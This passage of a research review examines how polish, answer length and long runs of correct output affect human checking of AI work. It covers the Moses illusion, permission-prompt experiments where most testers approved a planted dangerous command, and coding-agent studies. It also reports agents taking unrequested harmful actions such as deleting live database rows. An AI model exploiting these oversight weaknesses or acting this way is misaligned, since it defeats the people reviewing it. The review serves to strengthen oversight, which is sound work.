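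Polished writing might also make checking easier. A reviewer can find a wrong figure faster in a clear table than in a rambling paragraph, and in Lijo's model a faster search lowers the escape rate.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easily a person takes in information. They theorize that easy material feels familiar, and that people take familiarity as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested this with 229 students and 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some statements appeared in colors that stood out against a white screen, such as blue, and others in fainter colors, such as yellow. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, they judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often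 as chance predicts, and the easy ones more often than that, whether or not they were true.

The effect of color contrast on whether people judge a statement true was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and may not be reliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to judge them true. Combined with earlier studies, these results made the effect look less robust than researchers had thought.

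Color is a poor stand-in for good prose. Rhyme is a little closer, because it changes the wording but keeps the meaning. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) describes an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people accepted a saying more readily when it rhymed ("woes unite foes") than when it didn't.

Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and people tend to rate repeated statements as truer. Researchers have studied this effect far more than the effects of color or rhyme. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) drew on 182 studies with 31,184 participants. If an AI report gives the same wrong figure in its summary, body and conclusion, the figure might gain some credibility, although the reviewer also has three chances to catch the error.

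These experiments measured belief in single sentences. They suggest that people may trust text slightly more when it is easy to read, but the participants weren't reviewing anything, so the results don't show whether they would have checked such text less.

### Moses and the ark

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although many of them know that the ark was Noah's. This failure to notice a wrong word that fits its context is called the *Moses illusion*. The error is subtle because the question still makes sense with the wrong name.

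Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. They warned people that some questions might be unanswerable, but people still gave the expected answer to 52% of the faulty ones, even though they knew the relevant facts. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that the illusion disappeared when the name was "Nixon", which doesn't fit the context at all.

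Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people. In the second, 200 people answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. The instructions said that some questions were impossible to answer, and every question had an option for saying it was impossible. People chose that option for 32% of the faulty questions and 2% of the sound ones. They gave the expected answer to 53% of the faulty questions, and still did so 52% of the time when the researchers counted only the questions for which a person could later supply the right name.

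This qualifies the earlier finding by Richter and colleagues that people with relevant knowledge reject false statements quickly. Such people may catch a plainly false statement but often miss one that closely resembles the truth. The usual explanation is that readers compare a sentence only roughly with what they know, and Moses is similar enough to Noah that they miss the error. Expertise reduces the illusion, so a tax lawyer would catch more wrong rules than a layperson, but probably not all of them.

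How people use a sentence also affects whether they notice an error in it. When Erickson and Mattson put the name first ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether the statement was true, the error rate fell from 52% to 27%. The original question draws attention to the number of animals and away from the name. Similarly, someone using an AI answer to get a task done is looking for what they need and may take the rest for granted. A reviewer who judges each claim separately should catch more errors.

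Paying for accuracy helped only slightly. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's third experiment, some students won 30 euro cents for each right answer and lost 30 for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. They gave the expected answer to 40% of the faulty questions, compared with 48% among students who had nothing at stake. Stakes had a much larger effect when Shaw and Nave combined them with feedback, so motivation may do little for reviewers who never find out what they missed. (Whether such people fail to look or fail to see is a question for a later section.)

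The Moses illusion is good evidence that people can miss an error that fits its context, even when they know enough to catch it, have been warned that there are errors, and haven't first seen a run of good outputs. It is weaker evidence about polish, because the illusion depends on how well one word fits, and a clumsily written question could contain the same wrong name.

### Does harder print help?

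Song and Schwarz gave 32 students the Moses question in either a plain black font or a harder-to-read gray script font. With the plain font, 15 of 17 students (88%) missed the error and answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 (53%) with the script. In a second experiment, 60 students read a question about what swallowed Joshua, when the biblical figure was Jonah. The error was missed by 47% of those who read the question in plain print and 23% of those who read it in script.

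The harder print also made students worse at answering a question with no error. When asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, 88% of those reading plain print correctly answered Switzerland, but only 53% of those reading script did. Students who struggled to read seem to have become less willing to give the obvious answer, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, that is largely a shift in criterion. But some students did detect the error in the Moses question. The share who answered "can't say", the correct response to a faulty question, rose from 6% to 40%, and nobody gave that answer to the Switzerland question.

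Other researchers have had mixed results with the Moses question. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect of the font among 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston. *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)* (Kwon, 2024) reports a small student replication that did find one.

| Experiment | People | Warned of faulty questions? | Answered "two", plain print | Answered "two", hard print |
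|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz | 32 | Yes | 88% | 53% |
| Meyer and colleagues | 539 | No | 69% | 66% |
| Kwon | 51 | Yes | 92% | 69% |

The experiment that found no effect was the largest, so by size alone it should count most. The p-value of .04 in Kwon's replication is also borderline, and an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about .08. But the two experiments that found an effect warned people about faulty questions, while the largest gave no warning, so hard-to-read print may help only people who already expect errors. If so, the two small experiments are more relevant to AI review, because reviewers are meant to look for errors, but together they tested only 83 people.

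The evidence on puzzles is much clearer, and it shows that hard-to-read print makes almost no difference to how many people solve. In 2007, Alter and colleagues reported that among 40 Princeton students, those given hard-to-read print solved more puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people. Those with normal print solved an average of 1.43 of three puzzles, and those with hard-to-read print 1.42. In the four experiments that recorded time, people took slightly longer with the hard-to-read print (53 seconds versus 50), so a reviewer who spends more time on a text isn't necessarily checking it more.

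An AI company would therefore have little reason to make its output harder to read, since the benefit is doubtful and the change could cause false alarms and slow people's work. These results also make it less likely that legible print explains why people accept AI text. If polish reduces checking, it probably does so through the wording, the structure or the look of a finished product.

### When the work looks finished

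The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) has data on how people respond to finished-looking work. It used AI classifiers to look for 11 kinds of user behavior in 9,830 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. Users behaved differently in the 1,209 conversations where Claude produced an *artifact*, such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

| What users did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
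|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

When there was an artifact, users gave more direction and questioned the result less, as we would expect if they treated finished-looking work as finished. The drop in questioning is a little more surprising because users also refined their work more often when there was an artifact. Across the whole sample, conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include a question about Claude's reasoning.

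The comparison can't show that the artifacts caused the difference, because users chose what to ask for. Someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about a legal problem, and would question the output less even if the page looked rough. Claude's ordinary answers are also fluent, so the comparison is between different kinds of work, not more and less polished versions of the same work.

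Like other chat records, the index also doesn't record checks that users make outside the chat. A programmer can run the code, and a manager can show a draft to a colleague or compare it with the source. People probably make more of these checks on artifacts than on ordinary answers, since they can use artifacts elsewhere. The gaps are only three to five points, so outside checks could account for all of them. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. It also left out conversations without several exchanges, so both groups exclude people who accepted the first output and left, and those people may have checked least.

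### Longer answers

Experiments on the length of AI answers avoid some of these problems because researchers control what people see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three older language models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In the main test of length, 179 people judged 40 answers each. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of the model's confidence. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the bare statements were typically nine. Different people saw the same answer with different explanations, so length varied while correctness stayed the same.

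Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person rates a right answer higher than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, and the evidence favored no real difference. The extra text seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

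People in this experiment could hardly check the answers. Most lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice questions, and participants were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions. The result therefore shows that length raises trust among people who have few other ways to judge an answer. An expert reviewer with access to the sources might use a longer explanation to find a faulty step.

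Wording also had a strong effect. People were much less confident in an answer when it began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the ratings for which this wording matched the model's own confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers respond to cues in AI text, and those cues help if they vary with accuracy. An explanation that is equally long and assured for every answer doesn't help readers tell which answers are right.

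In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to review AI answers to 15 reasoning problems, such as whether a statement rests on a particular assumption, and measured the errors they caught. Each answer gave an analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct, and the researchers planted a wrong conclusion in the other seven. They sorted the answers into three groups by length. Their estimates also allow a rough calculation of sensitivity.

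| Length of answer | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) | Correct answers rejected | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% | 0.99 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% | 0.32 |

People caught wrong answers most often when the answers were of medium length, and did no better than guessing when they were short. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a medium-length answer may give readers enough reasoning to engage with without overwhelming them. That is possible, but the data can't establish it. The intervals are wide, and those for medium and long answers overlap. With seven wrong answers across three groups, each catch rate rests on only two or three problems. Each problem also had an answer of only one length, so the medium group may have contained errors that were easier to spot. The statistical model allowed for how hard each problem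 was, but with so few problems it can't reliably separate difficulty from length.

The overall catch rate may be more informative than the differences. Friedman and colleagues changed only the conclusions, so anyone who followed a wrong answer's reasoning to the end could see that it contradicted the conclusion. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end". But reviewers missed most of the errors in the short and long answers and nearly half in the medium ones, although they knew their task was to judge whether the answers were correct. Answers may therefore only need to look coherent to get past many readers.

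"Long" in this experiment meant at most 150 words, which takes less than 40 seconds to read. The results say little about a twenty-page report, where a reviewer has to decide which parts to read closely and may tire before the end. (Where errors fall within long texts is a matter for the section on designing evaluations.)

### The same error in rough and polished prose

The claim that polish by itself reduces checking is plausible but largely untested. None of these experiments put the same error in a rough and a polished version of one AI document and counted how many reviewers caught it in each, and none used a document of several pages. The comparison by Steyvers and colleagues comes closest because it held correctness fixed, but it varied length rather than polish and measured confidence, not how many errors people caught.

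To test directly whether polished writing reduces checking, researchers would plant one wrong figure in a report of several pages and give half of the reviewers a version with the same content in clumsier prose. They would also need to record whether reviewers opened the sources, because if fewer reviewers caught the error in the polished version, they could have checked less or checked as much and missed it more often. If each person reviewed one report, the experiment would need nearly 400 reviewers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who caught the error.

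The rough version would need to be written carefully, because typos and awkward sentences might make reviewers more cautious but might also keep them busy correcting the language. A reviewer who fixed twenty commas could feel thorough and still miss a wrong figure. Polished writing would then appear to improve checking only because it had removed a distraction.

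## How many good outputs does it take?

Researchers can't yet say how many good outputs in a row it takes for checking to fade, if it fades at all. They have measured the decline in minutes, outputs, sessions and weeks, often without measuring the share of errors people caught. In the largest experiment, most reviewers approved a dangerous command even when it came early.

### Ten minutes

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether a few minutes of AI help makes people give up sooner on their own work. In three experiments, 1,222 people solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. Some had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fractions, the researchers gave the chatbot the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got a correct one at once. The chatbot then disappeared without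 warning, and everyone did three more questions alone. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so people who skipped a question were giving up on it rather than avoiding a mistake.

| Last three questions | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
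| Reading | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the chatbot helped weak solvers pass that test. The second experiment screened people before they had any help, and the gap shrank to three points. The gap was larger among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They skipped 13% of the questions, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

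None of these people were checking AI output, but the result matters here because checking also takes effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that an AI that finishes tasks in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. If so, recomputing an AI's figure would also feel harder, and a reviewer might check less after ten minutes with the AI without trusting it any more than before. Everyone with AI in a given experiment had it for the same number of questions, so the experiments don't show how the effect depends on the length of the run, and two good answers might have as much effect as twelve.

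In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), thirteen volunteers at an industrial research lab had to check and correct AI-drafted plans for answering questions such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. Each plan divided the work among several AI agents and could contain errors. The volunteers worked through eight questions in two sessions of four, and each question took about eight minutes.

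Early in the session, participants often checked intermediate results, sometimes by redoing the arithmetic themselves. In the second half, they hurried to finish and accepted plausible-looking results with lighter checks. The decline began after roughly 15 to 35 minutes of work, whether "second half" means after two questions or after four. The researchers observed this decline but did not count checks.

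The researchers call this a "trust-fatigue paradox", because trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale while checking fell. But the two ratings measured different things. Before the study, participants rated the accuracy of information from language models in general. Afterwards, they rated one feature of the planning tool, which merged or split steps for them. They may have trusted that feature from the start.

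Fatigue explains the decline in checking better than a good record does, since participants were there to fix faulty plans and were often reminded that the AI made mistakes. If fatigue was the cause, checking should have recovered at least partly after the break between sessions, but He et al. don't report whether it did.

### Fifty prompts

The best evidence on the number of outputs comes from permission prompts, in which an AI agent asks a person to approve a command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research vendor for a coding study, used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run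 even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That is a steep fall relative to the starting rate, but it explains very few of the misses. In all, 910 testers approved the command. If testers had caught it at the early rate of 17%, about 874 would still have approved it, so the decline accounts for about 36 misses, or 4% of the total. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts count as "early", so the catch rate may already have fallen by then. Still, for the decline to explain even half of the misses, testers would have had to catch about 57% of dangerous commands at the very start.

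The experiment therefore supports the claims that checking fades and that most people never start, but never starting accounted for many more of the missed commands. It doesn't show why so many testers missed the command early. They may have accepted prompts by default, stopped reading them months before at work, or decided that reading them wasn't worth the trouble.

That last possibility is reasonable in a test environment, where the tester loses nothing if a file is deleted. But suppose that, on a real project, reading a command properly takes ten seconds and always reveals any danger, while approving a dangerous one loses an eight-hour day of work. Reading every command then saves time overall if more than about one in 2,900 is dangerous. For a developer who sees 100 prompts a day, that is one dangerous command in about six weeks of work. Someone who expects them less often could sensibly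 approve everything without reading it, if the worst outcome really is a lost day.

### Did the same people check less?

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people at different points and doesn't track how any one person's checking declines. The results therefore depend on how the researchers chose where to swap in the command, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they chose at random.

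Even putting the swap at random positions might not be enough, because only testers who reached a 51st prompt could see it that late, and people who approve prompts without reading them get through more in an hour. Suppose that 30% of testers are careful and catch 45% of dangerous commands at any point in the session, while the other 70% catch 5%. The average catch rate early in the session is 17%. If only the careless testers get past 50 prompts, the rate falls to 5% even though no tester has become less careful.

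This example is extreme, and some real fading seems likely. But to measure it, the researchers would have to choose the position in advance, have everyone work through the same number of prompts, and include the results of testers who quit.

Chance is a less serious problem. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the late group, but even with only 100, a catch rate of 5% would have a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%, still below 17%.

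The fall could mean that testers became worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones, or that they needed stronger evidence of harm before refusing a command. We can't tell which because Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands.

The testers' expertise is also unclear. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", but *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about the announcement, reproduces a chart whose caption calls them "paid developers". A developer is more likely to recognize a destructive command than someone who mainly tries out websites.

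Anthropic also had a product at stake. It published the experiment to explain why an automatic check would replace most permission prompts, and a low human catch rate strengthened that case. That doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but it is a reason to want the full method and an independent repetition. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic concedes that the automatic check is arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action. The 13.6% describes how people typically review prompts, and a careful person may do far better.

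People approve harmful actions outside the laboratory too. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions are unusual and a model graded the harm, so this figure is not an escape rate, but it suggests that the artificial setting doesn't fully explain the misses in the experiment.

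### When reviewers expect danger

People catch far more threats when they know what to look for. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. More than 40,000 plays produced 409,000 decisions, about ten per play. Players missed about a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The game warned players about threats, and about 34% of its commands were dangerous. Either of these differences, or easier commands, could have raised the catch rate.

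The pattern within a run was also different in the game, where players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands, then more again towards the end. The site's author compared plays with the same number of completed commands, so careless players lasting longer doesn't explain this pattern, though it might explain the decline in Anthropic's experiment. The game is still weak evidence of fading, because ten commands is a short run and players had just seen several threats, so they had no reason to think the agent was safe. The late rise in misses may only show that players rushed their decisions as time ran out.

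### Approving commands, rejecting plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, up from 93% in an earlier post. That post also described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Growing carelessness might explain the rise, but the users and the AI models also changed over the same period, and a better agent should get fewer refusals.

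Such a high approval rate doesn't by itself establish that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic says it suggests they do. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9%, and a careless reviewer might approve just as many. The experiment is much better evidence of carelessness because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

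Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work, which suggests that they don't accept whatever an AI puts in front of them.

The difference has several possible causes. A plan may have more wrong with it than a single command. Users may also reject a plan without finding an error, because they have changed their minds or want a different approach. Plans vary more than permission prompts, so habituation should be weaker. On the economic view, a plan is worth a minute's reading because one decision about it can determine an hour of work. Grigorev's evening fit this pattern: he challenged a plan that included a hundred new resources, but approved the later command without questioning it.

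Many users have also stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. The 97% approval rate therefore leaves out many commands that users allowed. A study of people who still answer prompts may also miss those who check least.

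### Fifty sessions to 750

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks the use of Claude Code over a longer period. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The rise in auto-approval therefore may not mean that people checked less.

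Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This can be a sensible way to check software, because a programmer can run the finished code and undo most mistakes. In a broader sample of actions by agents that other companies built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

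But part of the rise in interruptions may come from the switch to auto-approval itself. Someone who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one. After switching, the same person has to interrupt it instead, so interruptions would increase even if the person objected no more often than before.

Most interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. If that 32% applies to users at every level of experience, interruptions to inform or correct the agent rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9% as users gained experience. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns finish without interrupting.

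The two groups may also be different kinds of people. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so someone had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that manual approval is the default for new users, some of whom would have turned it off as soon as they learned how.

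A better agent could also explain some of the change. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On the economic view, people should intervene less when the agent succeeds more often.

Experienced users may be checking less carefully, or they may only have changed how they check. We could find out by planting the same errors in AI output for new and experienced users and counting how many each group caught before the errors did harm. If experienced users caught as many as new ones, they would have found an easier way to check. The result might well depend on the type of error. A programmer who tests the code afterwards can still catch a bug, but testing can't restore a deleted database. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds,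 so a user who looks away briefly may miss the chance to interrupt.

### Four weeks

Among studies that followed the same people throughout, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) has the longest run of correct outputs. Its 67 participants attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged four news headlines with pictures as real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot tried to persuade them of the correct answer. The researchers had removed the items it got wrong in testing, so participants should have had a run of 12 correct outputs.

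| | Week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, before using the chatbot that day | Down 6.8 points (not significant) |
| Accuracy alone, after using the chatbot that day | Down 15.3 points |
| Agreement with the chatbot | 20.9% to 28.5% |
| Questions to the chatbot | 12.8% to 15.6% |

People agreed with the chatbot more as the weeks passed, and most of the change had come by the second session, after only four discussions. They didn't necessarily become less careful, since the chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 points while they were using it, which gave them good reason to listen. They also kept asking it questions. The share of questions rose to 17.7% in week 2 and then fell, ending slightly above where it began. Both measures come from counting keywords, so a polite "that makes sense" counts the same as real agreement.

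The fall in unaided accuracy is more worrying for review. It came almost entirely from people mistaking more fake items for real ones. Their accuracy on real items held steady, so they had become worse at telling the two apart, which signal detection theory calls a drop in sensitivity. Someone reviewing AI output who lost the same ability would miss more errors even while trying just as hard.

Rani and colleagues can't show that the chatbot caused this, because the study had no group working without it. Participants may have grown bored with the study or drawn harder items in later weeks. Much of the effect seems to have been temporary, since people did better at the start of a session than you would expect from the end of the previous one. Either tiredness or a short spell of dependence on the chatbot could explain that. Of the 105 people who began, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded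 another 10 for failing attention checks, so the results describe the more persistent and attentive participants.

The task also differed from AI review because participants judged news without AI, and nobody tested whether they would notice the chatbot making a mistake. They might have become worse at spotting fake pictures but still been able to catch a wrong claim in a conversation.

### An unbroken streak

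In a plan published in May 2026, researchers describe how they would directly test the effect of runs of correct outputs. They would give 200 people a simulated task of detecting phishing emails with an AI, then measure how a streak of accurate advice affects their ability to notice when the AI fails. The researchers expect a streak to lead people to replace careful analysis with quick judgments. There are no results yet.

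The closest existing result is from Beck and colleagues, who found that it made no difference whether the first three AI figures people checked were all right or all wrong. Three may be too few. Anthropic's experiment suggests 50 might be enough, but it can't isolate the effect of a streak, because someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has also been working longer and may be tired or eager to finish.

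Researchers could separate these causes by having everyone review 50 outputs, with the same subtle error planted in the last one. For half of the reviewers, the first 49 would be correct. For the other half, one of those 49, say the fortieth, would contain an obvious error. Both groups would have done the same amount of work, so if the second group caught the subtle error more often, that would show that the unbroken record matters, not just the time spent.

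Two hundred people would be barely enough to detect even a large effect. If the catch rates were 17% and 5%, as in the permission-prompt experiment, two groups of 100 would have slightly less than an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. To find out how many good outputs it takes, a study would have to compare streaks of different lengths, such as 5, 20 and 50 outputs, and that would require more people or several planted errors per person. Planting several errors is a problem, though, because a reviewer who notices one no longer has an unbroken streak.

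## Does a visible error bring checking back?

A reviewer who has stopped looking closely may start again after the AI makes an obvious mistake. If the renewed care lasts, it partly reverses the decline in checking and helps the reviewer catch subtler mistakes later. It helps very little if the reviewer stops checking closely again after an output or two.

Suppose 2% of an AI's outputs contain an obvious error. If each error makes the reviewer careful for just the next output, the reviewer is careful about 2% of the time. If the effect lasts for 50 outputs, this rises to about 64%. But if a better AI makes obvious errors a tenth as often, the reviewer is careful only about 10% of the time, even when the effect lasts for 50 outputs.

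Checking more is only one possible reaction to a visible error. An editor who finds an invented quotation in an AI draft might trust the AI less, write the next article without it, or keep using it and check every quotation. Only the checking helps to catch the next error in an AI draft.

### Thirty-six programmers

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran the most direct test with AI output. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a visible error, in an order that varied between participants. Every function had to pass automatic checks before the participant could move on. The functions with visible errors failed these checks, and a comment explained the problem. Those with silent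 defects passed. The instructions had stated that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They fixed 12 of the 24 that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. Taken at face value, these counts mean that a single good output was enough to undo the effect of the failure. Grigorev's lapse also came after a stretch of uneventful work.

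But the 1 of 11 comes from only six people. If they had fixed one more defect, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The defects also varied in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but 11 tasks are too few for a reliable adjustment. And for those six people, the silent defect was always the last task of the round, when they may have been keen to finish. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

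Overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% versus 39%). The correct figure for "after" may be 37%, since 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 add up to 13 of 35. But this comparison could easily hide a real effect, because "before" refers to the order within a round. Everyone had seen a visible failure by the second round, so half of the "before" tasks came after one. Comparing only first-round tasks would be fairer, though it would halve an already small sample.

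A much larger change followed the feedback between rounds, when participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

| Silent-defect tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

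People were no more likely to check in the second round, but their checks were more successful. One participant, who had failed a task that had seemed fine, explained that "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice could account for some of the improvement, because there was no comparison group without feedback. Still, the result resembles what Shaw and Nave found when they gave people incentives and feedback.

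Feedback that a function was wrong even though it passed the automatic checks may also give the programmer a reason to distrust both the agent and the checks. In a visible failure, the checks catch the bad function, so the programmer learns that the agent can be wrong but also that the checks work.

### Checks that could not have found the defect

In 23 of the 71 cases, participants checked only in a generic way, by rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. In another six, they relied on the required checks alone.

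One task shows why checking after a visible error often fails. The function had to add up each member's approved charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the bug. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the code would show the full charge instead of a zero balance. To think of that test, a participant had to ask what could go wrong with this function. A programmer who has just seen a failure may be more willing to check but still not know what to test.

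Even good evidence was not always enough. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases and recognized the problem in 30 of them. (Why people overlook what is in front of them is a matter for the next section.)

Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 misses (79%). Those who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so five more minutes of looking wouldn't necessarily have helped the others find the defect.

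Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed, on a five-point scale.

### Learning from a failure in training

In older experiments with simulated machinery, the effect of a failure lasted much longer. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) reports one in which 88 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault, and the students could open the relevant readings to confirm it before ordering a repair. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It was then right 5 or 20 times in a row, depending on the group, and wrong again at the end. The other half had the same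 run of correct diagnoses without the early failure.

The early failure sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking stayed high even as trust recovered, so a researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off. In the longer, two-hour session, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and neither figure changed significantly over time.

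The students' responses to the final wrong diagnosis are harder to interpret.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, an early failure significantly cut the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis, from 20% to 4.5%. But nearly all of that difference came from the short run of diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, an early failure changed the number who followed the wrong one by only one student. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people keep checking more after a failure, but much weaker evidence that they keep catching more errors.

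In the top row, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses and no failure followed the wrong one less often than those who had seen only five. This difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people check less carefully after a longer streak of correct outputs.

The extra checking lasted for two hours among the students, but one correct task seemed to undo the effect among the programmers. The programmers' result may be a fluke, but the tasks were also very different. The students were already checking nearly everything. They had practiced on earlier days, knew which readings to open and could open them with a few clicks. The programmers had to invent a new test for each function. A visible error may therefore be better at keeping up a routine check than at prompting people to work out a new one. Opening every source an AI cites is closer to the students' task,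 and looking for a false assumption in its code is closer to the programmers'.

### Only the same kind of error

People who have seen a system fail in one way do not necessarily look for other failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students on a similar spacecraft simulation, in which the aid also sounded an alarm when a fault occurred. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten faults in training.

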